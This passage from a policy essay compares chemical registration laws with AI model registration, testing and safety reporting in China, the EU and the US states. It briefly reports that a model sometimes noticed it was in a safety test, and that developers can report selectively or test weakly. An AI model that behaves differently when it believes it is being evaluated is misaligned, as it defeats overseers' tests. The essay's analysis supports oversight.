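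Suppose rats in a 90-day study show no ill effects at 100 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The default factors divide this by 4 because rats have a faster metabolism than humans, by 2.5 for other differences between the species, by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, and by 2 because 90 days is much shorter than a lifetime. Together they divide it by 200, which gives a safe dose of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day. If a person who wipes down a kitchen with the product takes in 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, the ratio of intake to safe dose is 0.2. If spraying it raises the intake to 0.8 milligrams, the ratio is 1.6, and the company has to weaken the product, add precautions or advise against spraying.

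The arithmetic is simple, and another toxicologist can follow it and object to any step. The weakest input is usually exposure, which the company often has to estimate with a model, using what its customers say about their own processes. The company must assess exposure only if the substance meets certain hazard criteria, so a gap in the hazard data can also remove the need for exposure data.

### Permitted substitutes for testing

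A company can meet many of these requirements without running the specified test. EU law allows animal tests only as a last resort. Stoykova reports that the European Commission first expected REACH compliance to require tests on 2.6 million animals, and that the total has already doubled.

Before running new tests, a registrant must review existing studies, records of human exposure, results from cell cultures, and computer models that predict toxicity from molecular structure. It may combine several weak pieces of evidence into one argument. It may also skip a test that makes no sense for the substance. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) notes that registrants must always provide a full set of physical and chemical data but may omit items because of the substance's properties. For example, particle size does not apply to a liquid.

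The most common substitute for animal data is read-across, which means inferring the properties of one substance from tests on similar ones. In 2016, *Toward Good Read-Across Practice (GRAP) Guidance* reported that about 75 percent of REACH dossiers used it for at least one property. About 150,000 of the roughly 850,000 study documents in the registrations were read-across.

Read-across reduces animal testing and is often sound, but it can go wrong. The body converts hexane, a chain of six carbon atoms, into a compound that damages nerves, and workers who breathed the vapour have lost feeling in their hands and feet. Someone who had tests only on pentane and heptane, which have five and seven carbon atoms, would probably expect hexane to resemble them and miss this danger. A complete REACH dossier may thus contain a good deal of data about some other chemical, and the value of that data depends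 on the argument connecting the two chemicals.

### The American premanufacture notice

The notice that a US company sends EPA before making a new chemical contains much of the same information as an AI model registration, but differs on testing. It gives the chemical's identity, expected production volume, uses, disposal and likely worker exposure. Creager found that more than 90 percent of early notices included this information.

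The only health and environmental information the company must supply is the test data it possesses or controls and a description of anything else it knows or can reasonably find out. A company that has never tested its chemical can therefore file a complete notice that contains nothing about toxicity.

Most companies submitted little test data with their notices. In *Chemical Regulation*, testimony to Congress from its audit office, Stephenson (2009) gave EPA's estimate that 85 percent of notices lacked any health or safety test data. According to *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy*, 67 percent lacked health or environmental data of any kind. Stephenson's explanation was that companies had no incentive to run tests that might take over a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Large animal studies can take that long and cost that much, but mutation tests are quicker and cheaper.

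In 1979 EPA proposed to decide case by case which tests a notice should report, and to declare notices invalid if required information was missing. Creager quotes a Dow executive who replied for the industry: "We want the invalidation concept completely removed." By 1982 EPA had reduced its test protocols to informal guidelines.

The 85 and 67 percent figures predate the 2016 amendments, but Congress did not add a basic set of tests for new chemicals in those amendments. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) still requires only information that a company knows or can reasonably ascertain. Within that limit, the rule requires more detail, such as whether consumers will spray a product indoors or brush it on outdoors, and for how long. A notice without the required information counts as incomplete, and EPA can refuse to review it.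 EPA says most notices still lack the detail it needs.

Where information is missing, EPA now makes cautious assumptions. A company with no exposure figures risks a worst-case estimate, so it has a reason to supply better figures. EPA complains that companies tend to do this only after seeing an unfavourable result, and that it then has to redo the assessment. But this approach rewards companies for data that make a chemical look safer, so a company that suspects its chemical causes mutations still gains little from confirming it.

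EPA staff fill gaps in toxicity data with models and comparisons to similar molecules. The EU accepts the same reasoning, called read-across, but under REACH the company must write out the argument and defend it.

Medicines give some idea of what compulsory tests can do. American drug regulators require tests for genetic damage, and Creager cites a finding that 7 percent of marketed drugs test positive for mutations, compared with 20 percent of commercial chemicals. The requirement may not explain the whole difference, because drug makers have their own reasons to drop a mutagen before giving it to patients. But the difference is consistent with the expectation that companies required to look for a problem will discard more of the products that have it.

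### China's security assessment

Among the AI regimes, China's comes closest to a compulsory set of tests. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing". If a product combines a chatbot with a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm, its provider files the chatbot with the provincial internet regulator and the two algorithms with the national one. Between them, the filings cover eight subjects:

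- risk management
- data protection
- technical documentation
- record keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- tests of robustness, accuracy and cybersecurity
- moderation of content

The security assessment for generative AI puts numbers on part of this. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the method in February 2024, and a national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks, including content that threatens state power, discrimination, infringement of privacy and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The provider then works through these steps:

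1. It inspects at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand. At least 96 percent must be acceptable.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover the 31 risks, and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of those in the sample.
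4. It writes at least 500 questions that the model ought to answer, so that a provider can't pass by blocking everything. The model may refuse no more than 5 percent.

As with REACH, the provider can't skip a subject, but unlike REACH, there is a pass mark. Each provider writes its own questions, however, so if one company scores 93 percent and another 91, the second may only have written harder questions. The tests also concern what a model says to the public, in line with the trigger for the filing. They would reveal little about whether a model can break into a bank's computers or help a trained biologist with a virus.

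### The EU's model documentation and safety report

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation. An annex lists the contents: the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, its input and output types, the design of the training process, where the data came from and how it was selected, the compute used and the energy consumed. A provider whose model presents systemic risk must also include its evaluation results and describe its red-team tests.

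An AI developer's documentation is quite close in subject matter to the technical dossier under REACH. A big difference is that a chemical company sends its dossier to ECHA, while an AI developer keeps its documentation and hands it over when the Commission asks. The notification under Article 52 only has to contain enough to show that the model meets the test for systemic risk.

The safety report is required by the Code of Practice that the Commission endorsed in August 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, in principle by the time it puts the model on the market. In the report, the signatory must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and must address four in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation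 of people; and loss of human control over the model. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen samples of testers' inputs and the model's outputs.

Two features have close parallels in chemicals. The developer has to describe foreseeable conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold, which partly serves the purpose of a boundary composition. The Code also allows a form of read-across. A developer can do less evaluation if its model is sufficiently similar to one that has been through the full process and scores no higher on a set of quick tests. The hexane case is a reason for care here too, because two models with the same quick-test scores may differ in something the tests don't measure.

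The report to the AI Office is the closest AI equivalent of a chemical safety report, but it lacks a shared calculation. A chemical company divides exposure by a safe dose and compares the result with 1. There is still no agreed equivalent of the safe dose for a model's hacking ability. A signatory of the Code defines its own risk tiers, chooses evaluations to place the model in one, and argues that the tier is acceptable.

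### The American states

California and New York require a transparency report from every frontier developer. The report needs little more than a release date, the model's intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large frontier developers must also provide summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Morrison Foerster notes that a model card, the description most developers already publish at release, meets the requirement if it contains these items.

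A large developer must also publish a safety framework, which covers more subjects. It must explain, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects the weights of unreleased models from theft, handles risks from using its own models internally, and takes national and international standards into account. Neither state prescribes a particular test or threshold, so how much a developer has to test depends mostly on the framework it wrote, which it must then follow.

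New York's disclosure statement is a much thinner document. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* gives the full list:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its main office and of each office in New York
- for a privately held company, everyone who owns 5 percent or more, and former owners of that size from the past five years
- for a publicly traded company, everyone who owns 50 percent or more, which will often mean nobody or only a parent company
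- three contacts, one of whom answers questions from the authorities

The developer doesn't have to name its models or say what they can do. A chemical register that worked this way would list manufacturers but not the chemicals they make. The state can still learn about the models from the published reports. The law may also let the new office at the Department of Financial Services ask about them, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". It is unclear whether the office will read this as permission to ask about models or only about the subjects on the list.

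| Type of information | REACH dossier | TSCA notice | China, generative AI | EU, systemic-risk model | California and New York, large developer's report | New York disclosure statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Identity and contacts | Identity and contacts | Identity and contacts | Identity and contacts | Website and contact channel | Names, addresses, owners, contacts |
| Product | Composition and impurities | Chemical identity | Model and service | Architecture, parameters, inputs and outputs | Release date, languages, types of output | None |
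| How the company made it | Manufacturing process | Process and volume | Training data | Training process, data, compute, energy | None | None |
| Uses | Known uses | Intended uses | Purpose of the service | Intended tasks and use policy | Intended uses and restrictions | None |
| Tests | Fixed list by tonnage, with substitutes | Existing data only | Question banks with pass marks | Evaluations that the developer selects | Summary of assessments under the developer's framework | None |
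| Company's own risk assessment | From 10 tonnes | None; EPA does it | Security assessment | Safety report, for signatories of the Code | Summary | None |

### Why chemical studies are comparable

A regulator can compare 90-day studies from two companies to see which chemical harms rats at the lower dose, because both studies follow a standard design. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, sets that design in its published test guidelines. The guideline for a 90-day feeding study specifies at least ten male and ten female rodents in each group, at least three doses and an untreated group, and lists the organs to weigh and examine.

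A second set of rules, good laboratory practice, governs how a laboratory works. The laboratory must write a plan before it starts a study, put one named person in charge, keep the raw data, and have staff from outside the study check it. Government inspectors also visit the laboratory. The rules are a response to fraud discovered in 1976, when American inspectors found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which had done a large share of the country's toxicity testing, had been inventing results, some of them for animals that had already died.

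Under the OECD's system for the mutual acceptance of data, a member country must accept a safety study from another if the laboratory used OECD methods and good laboratory practice. Canada, for instance, requires companies that notify new substances to follow test conditions consistent with the OECD guidelines, according to *Use of new approach methodologies (NAMs) to meet regulatory requirements*. Registrants submit REACH dossiers in a common format using IUCLID, a database program that ECHA develops with the OECD, so each result goes in the same field whichever company enters it.

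Standardisation makes test results comparable, but it doesn't ensure that they are right. Stoykova reports that six of the most common OECD animal tests have given different outcomes when scientists repeated them. She also cites an analysis of 2,366 drugs in which animal tests predicted toxicity in humans barely better than chance. Her article argues for replacing animal tests, and drugs that reach such a dataset are an unusual sample, but the general point seems right.

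### What AI evaluations lack

As of 2026, the law does not require AI developers to use a comparable system. The EU, California and New York largely let developers choose their evaluations, and China leaves the questions to the provider. Outside groups run the same tests on many companies' models, which helps, but developers need not include the results in their filings.

Results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, show how much the test method matters. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems. When Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, tried the released version in April 2025, it measured about 10 percent. Both figures could be correct, since they came from what a toxicologist would call different studies. OpenAI may have let the model compute for longer or given it better tools, the two organizations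 used somewhat different sets of problems, and the released model was not identical to the one announced.

Some of this is a matter of time. The OECD adopted its first test guidelines in 1981, decades after companies began selling synthetic chemicals in bulk, and AI evaluators could likewise agree on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use and how to report the uncertainty. Other obstacles have no parallel in toxicology:

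- A guideline for testing rats works just as well after everybody has read it. A set of test questions loses much of its value once it is public, because the answers can end up in a model's training data. A standard for AI would have to publish the method and keep the questions secret.
- The dose that harms a rat doesn't depend on how cleverly the toxicologist phrases a request. A model's measured ability does, so a low score may only show that the testers gave up early.
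- Some models can tell that they are in a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked on this during safety evaluations, which raises the question of whether it would behave the same way outside them.

A REACH-style list of compulsory evaluations would be harder to write than it sounds, because if it specified only the names of the tests, the results companies filed would not be comparable.

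### Selective reporting

A company that runs its own tests can mislead with accurate results by choosing which ones to file. Suppose a chemical damages the liver, and a standard study has an 80 percent chance of detecting the damage. A company that runs one study has a 20 percent chance of getting a reassuring result. If it runs three independent studies and submits only the most favorable one, its chance of having a reassuring result to submit rises to 1 − 0.8³, or 49 percent.

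A provider can also raise its chance of reaching a pass mark by testing a model several times and reporting the best result. If a model gives acceptable answers 89 percent of the time and the Chinese method requires 90 percent, it has about a one in six chance of passing on 1,000 random questions. If the provider draws three fresh samples of 1,000 questions and reports the best, the chance rises to about 42 percent.

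AI developers have used their freedom to choose which test results to report. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, before releasing Llama 4. This was for marketing, not a safety filing, but a developer would have the same opportunity to choose among results in a safety filing.

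The chemical laws REACH and TSCA both require companies to hand over the relevant data they have, but an official can't ask for a study without knowing that it exists.

*Regulation (EU) 2025/2455 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) requires companies, from 2 November 2027, to notify ECHA "without delay" of the studies they commission to support a dossier or as part of a safety assessment under the EU's chemical laws. The notice gives the chemical, the title and scope of the study, the laboratory, and the planned start and end dates. The laboratory must send its own notice, so a company that wanted to hide a study would need the laboratory to break the law as well. When the dossier arrives, officials can compare the studies in it with those in the notices.

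The duty has some gaps. The notice doesn't include results, so officials still have to request them if the company doesn't submit them. The wording doesn't seem to cover an early experiment that a company does out of curiosity, before it expects to need a dossier or legal assessment. DuPont's rat studies of the early 1960s might have been exempt for that reason. Laboratories outside the EU have to report only where an agreement with their country provides for it, but the company that hired them must still report.

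The penalty for not notifying a study is also milder than under EU food law, which has a similar register of studies. Under food law, an application can fail because the company did not notify a study. Legislators decided not to link notification to market access for chemicals, because procedures differ so much between the various chemical laws, and left penalties to the member states. The EU chemicals regulation also lets ECHA commission studies itself, but only where existing procedures can't produce the results. ECHA can require a company to provide a free sample of the substance.

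None of the AI laws described here requires a developer to declare an evaluation before running it. A large developer in California or New York summarises the assessments it carried out under its own framework, so it helps decide which tests it must report. Leaving out an alarming result could still break the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a prosecutor would first have to learn of the result, perhaps from an employee.

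The chemical rule would be awkward to apply to AI models. A 90-day rat study is a single event with a contract and a start date, but a developer can run an automated evaluation on every saved version of a model, hundreds of times during training. A notice for each run would overwhelm the regulator. Often there would also be no laboratory to send the second notice, because developers run many of their evaluations on their own computers.

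## Whether sale depends on registration

Some registration laws forbid a company to sell until it has filed, while others let it file on the day of release or afterwards. A company that loses sales while information is missing has a reason to look for that information and work harder on its file. If it can sell without the information, the public bears the risk of any problems nobody has looked for.

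### No data, no market

REACH bars a company from making or selling a substance in the EU until the substance is registered. This "no data, no market" rule is Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006).

A company sends its dossier and a fee to ECHA, which has three weeks to check that the dossier is complete. If it isn't, ECHA tells the company what is missing and sets a deadline. If the company misses the deadline or sends a second incomplete dossier, ECHA rejects the registration and keeps the fee. If the dossier is complete, ECHA issues a registration number, and the registration counts from the day the company submitted the dossier. The number appears on the safety data sheet sent to customers, so they can see whether a supplier has one.

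The company may start production or imports before it receives its registration number, once three weeks have passed without an objection from ECHA. Companies that register jointly must also wait until three weeks have passed without an objection to the lead registrant's dossier.

### What the completeness check tests

The European Parliament and Council barred ECHA from judging the quality of the data at this stage. ECHA must give a registration number to a company that submits sound studies showing that its substance causes cancer, and must refuse one to a company that leaves out a required study of a harmless substance. Other parts of REACH, such as restriction and authorisation, can then deal with the carcinogen, but an authority has to start that process.

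A dossier also counts as complete if it contains proposals for the most expensive tests rather than their results. The company can then sell the substance while ECHA considers the proposal and a laboratory runs the study.

Very few dossiers fail. By March 2011, ECHA (2011) had issued registration numbers for 20,175 of the 20,723 dossiers that companies submitted by the first deadline, or 97 percent. Later, ECHA staff began to read the parts of a dossier that software can't check, such as a company's reasons for leaving out a test. According to Teknoscienze's *REACH News*, they sent back 329 dossiers, 20 percent of those they verified. Of these, 180 had problems with the identity of the substance and 136 with the reasons for skipping tests. About 95 percent of the returned dossiers passed at the second attempt, so ECHA rejected about 1 percent of the dossiers its staff had read. The figures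 for staff checks cover June 2016 to February 2017, according to the Food Packaging Forum.

An automatic check alone would presumably have passed many of those 329 dossiers, so the manual stage was worth adding. But the manual stage still checks only for missing items. ECHA's *Information on manual verification at completeness check* (2024) explains that staff do not assess the quality of the information.

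ClientEarth's *No data no market* (2023) argues that the rule in its title remains a slogan. The environmental law group estimates that "maybe 500" of some 26,000 registered substances are truly studied, tracked and understood. Few products of any kind would meet such a demanding standard, but the gap between the two figures suggests that a registration number guarantees little.

A planned reform would have made registration easier to lose by letting ECHA revoke registrations that break the rules, according to ChemRadar's *EU REACH Comprehensive Revision Plan (REACH 2.0) Put on Hold*. On 27 April 2026, the environment commissioner told the European Parliament that the Commission would not propose the revision. National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026) concludes that changes to the registration procedure no longer appear to be under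 consideration, although the Commission could still ask for more data on low-tonnage substances.

### Selling without a number

Some companies ignore the rule or don't know about it. After the last registration deadline in 2018, national inspectors checked 1,193 substances that needed a registration and found that 77 (6.5 percent) had none, according to Indian Chemical News' *6.5 % of inspected substances miss the required registration, says ECHA* (2020). Authorities usually responded with written advice or an order to comply, but there were also fines and some prosecutions, as ECHA's *REF-7 project report* describes.

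A later project focused on imports and found much worse results. One in three of the substances that inspectors checked in imported mixtures lacked a registration, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026). The inspectors chose their targets, so the figure doesn't describe imports in general. When they caught an offending product before customs released it, they nearly always turned it away or made the importer fix the problem first. Border officials can enforce a ban on chemicals because chemicals arrive in drums and containers, but they have no comparable chance to stop a model offered over the internet.

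### Why American companies gained from not looking

The original TSCA let a company start production if EPA took no action within 90 days. EPA generally needed evidence of risk, or of substantial exposure, before it could order tests.

A made-up example shows how this affected a company's incentives. A chemical will earn the company $10 million, and a $300,000 study has a 10 percent chance of revealing a hazard that ends sales.

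| | Company skips the study | Company runs the study |
|---|---|---|
| Sale allowed without the study | $10 million | 0.9 × $10 million − $0.3 million = $8.7 million |
| Sale forbidden without the study | $0 | $8.7 million |

A company that cares only about profit skips the study under the first rule and runs it under the second. REACH makes testing more attractive because ECHA issues a registration number whatever the study finds, so a bad result doesn't by itself end sales. A company also has less reason to hide a bad result if it can still get the registration, which is an advantage of a check that ignores quality.

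Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, made the fullest version of this argument, and aimed it mainly at the courts. People who sue over an illness need research to show that the product caused it. They usually have no case if the manufacturer has done none, while a manufacturer that has done research and found a hazard has produced the evidence against itself. Wagner concluded that it was "only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance".

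Wagner separates uncertainty that science can't remove from uncertainty that a company could have removed by paying for a test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a laboratory would need about six million rodents, too many for any practical study. A standard cancer study was expensive but possible, at $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s. Courts treated both kinds of uncertainty alike and required the injured person to supply the missing evidence.

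According to Wagner, the market didn't correct this. Customers assume that products are safe, and they rarely connect a cancer with something they handled twenty years earlier, so a tested chemical sells no better than an untested one. Competitors can also use the test results without paying for them. The threat of more tests or restrictions under TSCA could further discourage companies from testing.

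Her best evidence is a National Research Council comparison from the 1980s, which found no toxicity information for 76 to 82 percent of industrial chemicals, compared with 38 percent of pesticides and pesticide ingredients and 25 percent of drugs and drug ingredients. The law required many pesticides and drugs to be tested before sale. Industrial chemicals made in amounts above a million pounds a year had been tested no more often than other industrial chemicals, although more people were likely to be exposed to them.

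These figures fit Wagner's theory, but they would look much the same if companies just wanted to save money. The motive may not matter much for the design of a register, since neither a manager who fears a test's result nor one who doesn't want to pay for the test will run it voluntarily.

Wagner (2004) added that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money to discredit public research into their products. Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposed that liability law should make companies investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. She built on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's idea of a "knowledge remedy", in which a court makes the defendant pay for the missing research.

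### The asbestos ruling

Ignorance was not EPA's only problem. In 1991 it lost a case about one of the most thoroughly studied hazards in existence.

EPA began work on asbestos in 1979. A panel reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1986 the agency concluded that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk. In 1989 it banned most asbestos products in three stages. EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and cost $450 million to $800 million, which is very roughly $2 million to $5 million a life.

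Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals sent the asbestos rule back to EPA. The judges relied on TSCA's instruction to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. EPA had compared a world with no new rules to a world with no asbestos. The judges held that it should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, worked out the costs and benefits, and moved up one step at a time. EPA could choose a ban only after showing that no milder option would be adequate.

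Some of the criticism was fair. EPA's average obscured how expensive some parts were. The ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The agency had also declined to assess the materials that would replace asbestos, some of which were known carcinogens. But EPA had counted lives saved only up to the year 2000, and the judges would not let it use the later, uncounted ones to justify such costs. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so much of the benefit fell outside the calculation.

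After the asbestos ruling, EPA never again tried to prohibit a chemical under the old TSCA (Rothschild 2024). The ruling concerned a ban rather than a filing duty, but it showed how much proof EPA needed once a product was on sale. Because a hundred studies of asbestos had not been enough, the agency had little hope of banning a chemical that nobody had studied.

### A finding on each new chemical

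The 2016 amendments removed the "least burdensome" phrase and let EPA order tests without writing a rule first. They also reversed the default for new chemicals. EPA used to be able to let the 90 days run out. Now it must reach one of these conclusions before production can start:

- The chemical presents an unreasonable risk. EPA must restrict it.
- EPA has too little information to judge, or the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or people or the environment will meet it in substantial amounts. EPA must again impose restrictions.
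- The chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. The company can go ahead.

Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety* (2026) describes the required finding as stronger oversight but notes that Congress still set no minimum data for a notice under TSCA. Europe's REACH, by contrast, requires data but no official judgement on them.

EPA has 90 days to make this judgement and can extend that to 180. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, report that reviews since 2016 have taken more than 500 days on average, giving figures of both 502 and 512. They also report that EPA made about 185 decisions a year from 2017 to 2024, against more than 700 before the change. A company can therefore expect to wait more than five times the 90-day limit, and it can no longer start just because EPA has not responded.

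EPA has restricted 85 percent of new chemicals since 2016, up from about 24 percent. Bergeson and Engler attribute the increase to EPA restricting everything except low-hazard substances, whatever the data show. They work at a law firm that represents chemical companies, and their explanation reflects this. The increase could also mean that the old reviews missed risks. The notices contain so few test results that neither explanation is easy to prove.

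They add that some companies now prefer to launch new chemicals in the EU, which they call a paradox because REACH requires testing first. The preference may make sense, because a company can plan for a known list of tests and a three-week check more easily than for a cheap notice and a wait of unknown length.

Companies don't have to wait for any finding to sell chemicals already on the market. Bergeson and Engler count 15 final risk evaluations of existing chemicals and five final rules in nearly ten years. Companies or other parties are challenging all five rules in court. Bergeson and Engler also describe EPA as slow to use its new power to order tests, citing orders for nine chemicals issued in 2021, almost five years after the amendments.

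### China's filing

China's procedure for generative AI is the AI regime in which release most clearly depends on the authority's agreement. Sabio (2026), in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that sells help with filings, describes the usual course:

1. The provider works out which procedure applies. It needs a full filing if it built the model, fine-tuned it or runs its own copy of an open one. If its application only calls a model that another company has already filed, a lighter registration is usually enough.
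2. It approaches the internet regulator in the province where its Chinese company is based, and often files its algorithm in parallel.
3. It submits the forms, evidence of where the training data came from, and the security assessment.
4. It gives officials working accounts, so that they can test the product themselves.
5. It answers their questions and repairs what they object to, sometimes more than once.
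6. It receives a filing number and displays it in the product.

The live test differs greatly from the completeness check under REACH, in which ECHA's staff can issue a registration number without seeing the chemical. According to Sabio, a common cause of delay is a mismatch between the paperwork and the product, for example when the assessment describes a content filter that doesn't work in the test account.

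China does not guarantee a processing time. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian, who analysed more than 6,000 entries in the Chinese registers, puts the usual wait at two to five months. In July 2026 the regulator announced filings for seven services that run on users' own devices, including Apple Intelligence, which Apple had launched in the United States in October 2024. The review may explain only part of that delay, since Apple also needed a Chinese partner.

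The number of filings has grown quickly. According to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), 748 services had completed a filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, and 435 applications had completed the lighter registration. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records that the regulator added 72 services and 49 applications for March and April 2026. Sabio gives totals of 988 services and 598 applications as of 30 June 2026.

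Qian found that the register lists families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and that few developers have filed again for a new version. These totals therefore don't measure how many models officials have examined, and a developer faces the wait mainly at its first launch. Local governments also have reasons to want high numbers. Dozens of cities pay companies for each completed filing, typically 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000), whereas EPA has never paid a company for getting a chemical through review. Many of these cities also cite the number of local models as a sign of innovation.

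### New York, California and the EU

According to the text of New York's law on Public.Law, from 1 January 2027 a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. These conditions are undemanding, but the ban applies before sale and even before training, so it takes effect earlier in a product's life than almost any chemical rule.

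The developer only has to file the statement. The section sets no review period and does not require an official to approve the model. The statement must list only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer could complete it in an afternoon and then train any model it liked, subject to its other duties. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, which is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

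Under EU rules, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the test for systemic risk, but it can release the model without waiting for a reply. Providers of high-risk systems, however, will have to register them before putting them on the market once those rules apply in December 2027.

California requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model. A developer that fails to publish the report breaks the law, but it doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model and doesn't have to send the report to a state office first.

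| Regime | What the company must do first | What an official must do first | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| REACH | Register with the required data or test proposals | Nothing; may object within three weeks | Sale can start |
| TSCA, new chemicals, before 2016 | Send a notice 90 days ahead | Nothing | Production can start |
| TSCA, new chemicals, since 2016 | Send a notice | Reach a finding | The company must wait |
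| China, generative AI | File, and pass the assessment | Accept the filing | The company must wait |
| New York | File a disclosure statement and pay | Nothing | The developer can go ahead |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Notify within two weeks | Nothing | The developer can go ahead |
| California | Publish a report by the release date | Nothing | The developer can go ahead |

### Federal review in the United States

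As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, though several bills would change that. The older form of federal review was voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before release. The institute could test the models and comment on them but could not block their release.

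The US government may now be going much further by preventing the release of some models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a policy blueprint from an American advocacy group, asserts that the Trump administration "is regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The sentence doesn't name a model, an agency or a legal power. ARI is also campaigning for binding federal standards, and its case is stronger if the present system is arbitrary. The claim may still be true, but it isn't enough on its own to establish how often officials hold back a model, or whether they order a delay or merely ask for one.

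If officials do hold models back, they have more control over release than any of the three states with frontier AI laws. But it would be a poor form of control. A chemical company can read the list of tests for its tonnage band and start work, but a developer can't prepare for criteria it hasn't seen. Outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had stopped a model because it was dangerous or because its developer was out of favour. EPA had to defend its asbestos ban in court, whereas officials who make an informal request avoid that unless the developer is willing to sue the government.

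ARI wants to replace this with a written emergency power. An order to halt a model would lapse after 72 hours unless the government went to court, where it would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. EPA lost the asbestos case under a "substantial evidence" standard after ten years of preparation, although the "least burdensome" phrase was a large part of the reason. An agency with three days would depend heavily on tests already run, which is presumably one reason ARI also wants government examiners inside the process from the start.

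### Whether a paperwork requirement changes what companies do

The record of REACH suggests that making sale depend on registration can get companies to register. The earlier EU regulation let sales continue while authorities worked through priority lists, and after about a decade it had produced conclusions on 28 substances. Under REACH, companies had to register existing substances to keep selling them, and the first deadline alone brought registrations for 3,483.

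Companies respond to what the authority checks, however. When ECHA began reading the reasons for skipped tests, it found many missing or inadequate for a complete file, and the companies supplied them within the deadline. Nothing at that stage made them supply good reasons. What the paperwork contains therefore limits the effect of requiring it. New York will probably get accurate addresses from every large frontier developer, but the statement gives none of them a reason to test a model differently.

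China's filing contains more and probably has more effect. A provider whose model must refuse 95 percent of forbidden questions in a test will build a model that refuses them, but it has no similar reason to find out whether the model can write malicious software.

### Whether developers have reason to avoid testing for dangerous abilities

Some of the incentives that Wagner described apply to AI developers. In California and New York, a large developer writes its own safety framework and must follow it. If a test shows that a model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds, the developer has to add safeguards, delay the release or explain itself. The result can also be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A developer avoids these consequences if nobody tests the model thoroughly. These laws don't require frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue to assess catastrophic risk.

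Under the EU's rules, a developer can't escape the systemic-risk duties by knowing little about its model, because the threshold depends on compute. A developer that wants an exemption has to argue that its model is not among the most advanced, which requires test results. Signatories of the Code of Practice must also address the four listed risks, even if they would prefer not to investigate them.

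Wagner's argument about ignorance is also weaker for AI than for chemicals, because some AI harms appear quickly. She limited her argument to harms that appear long after exposure, and noted that it may not hold for those that appear at once. If a model helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, investigators may find the conversation logs within days. Her argument fits slow harms better, such as those from Bogen's hiring system, which ranks certain people a little too low for years.

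AI developers also measure some dangerous abilities for commercial reasons. Many customers will pay for a model that finds flaws in software, a skill that also helps attackers, whereas customers don't pay more for a solvent because it has been tested for cancer. Developers have less commercial reason to measure whether a model deceives its users or could help a novice make a pathogen. Once a model is public, outside researchers can test it for far less than the cost of an animal cancer study, so they may find dangers the developer didn't look for. If the developer uses a model only in-house, such dangers could go undetected indefinitely.

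Complete ignorance is unlikely at a large developer. It is easier to test gently. A team can give the model few attempts, withhold useful tools, stop at the first low score and truthfully report that the model stayed below the threshold. The public examples so far concern reports more than tests. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. This shows how a company can use its own definition to decide what it owes the public, though it doesn't show that OpenAI avoided any test.

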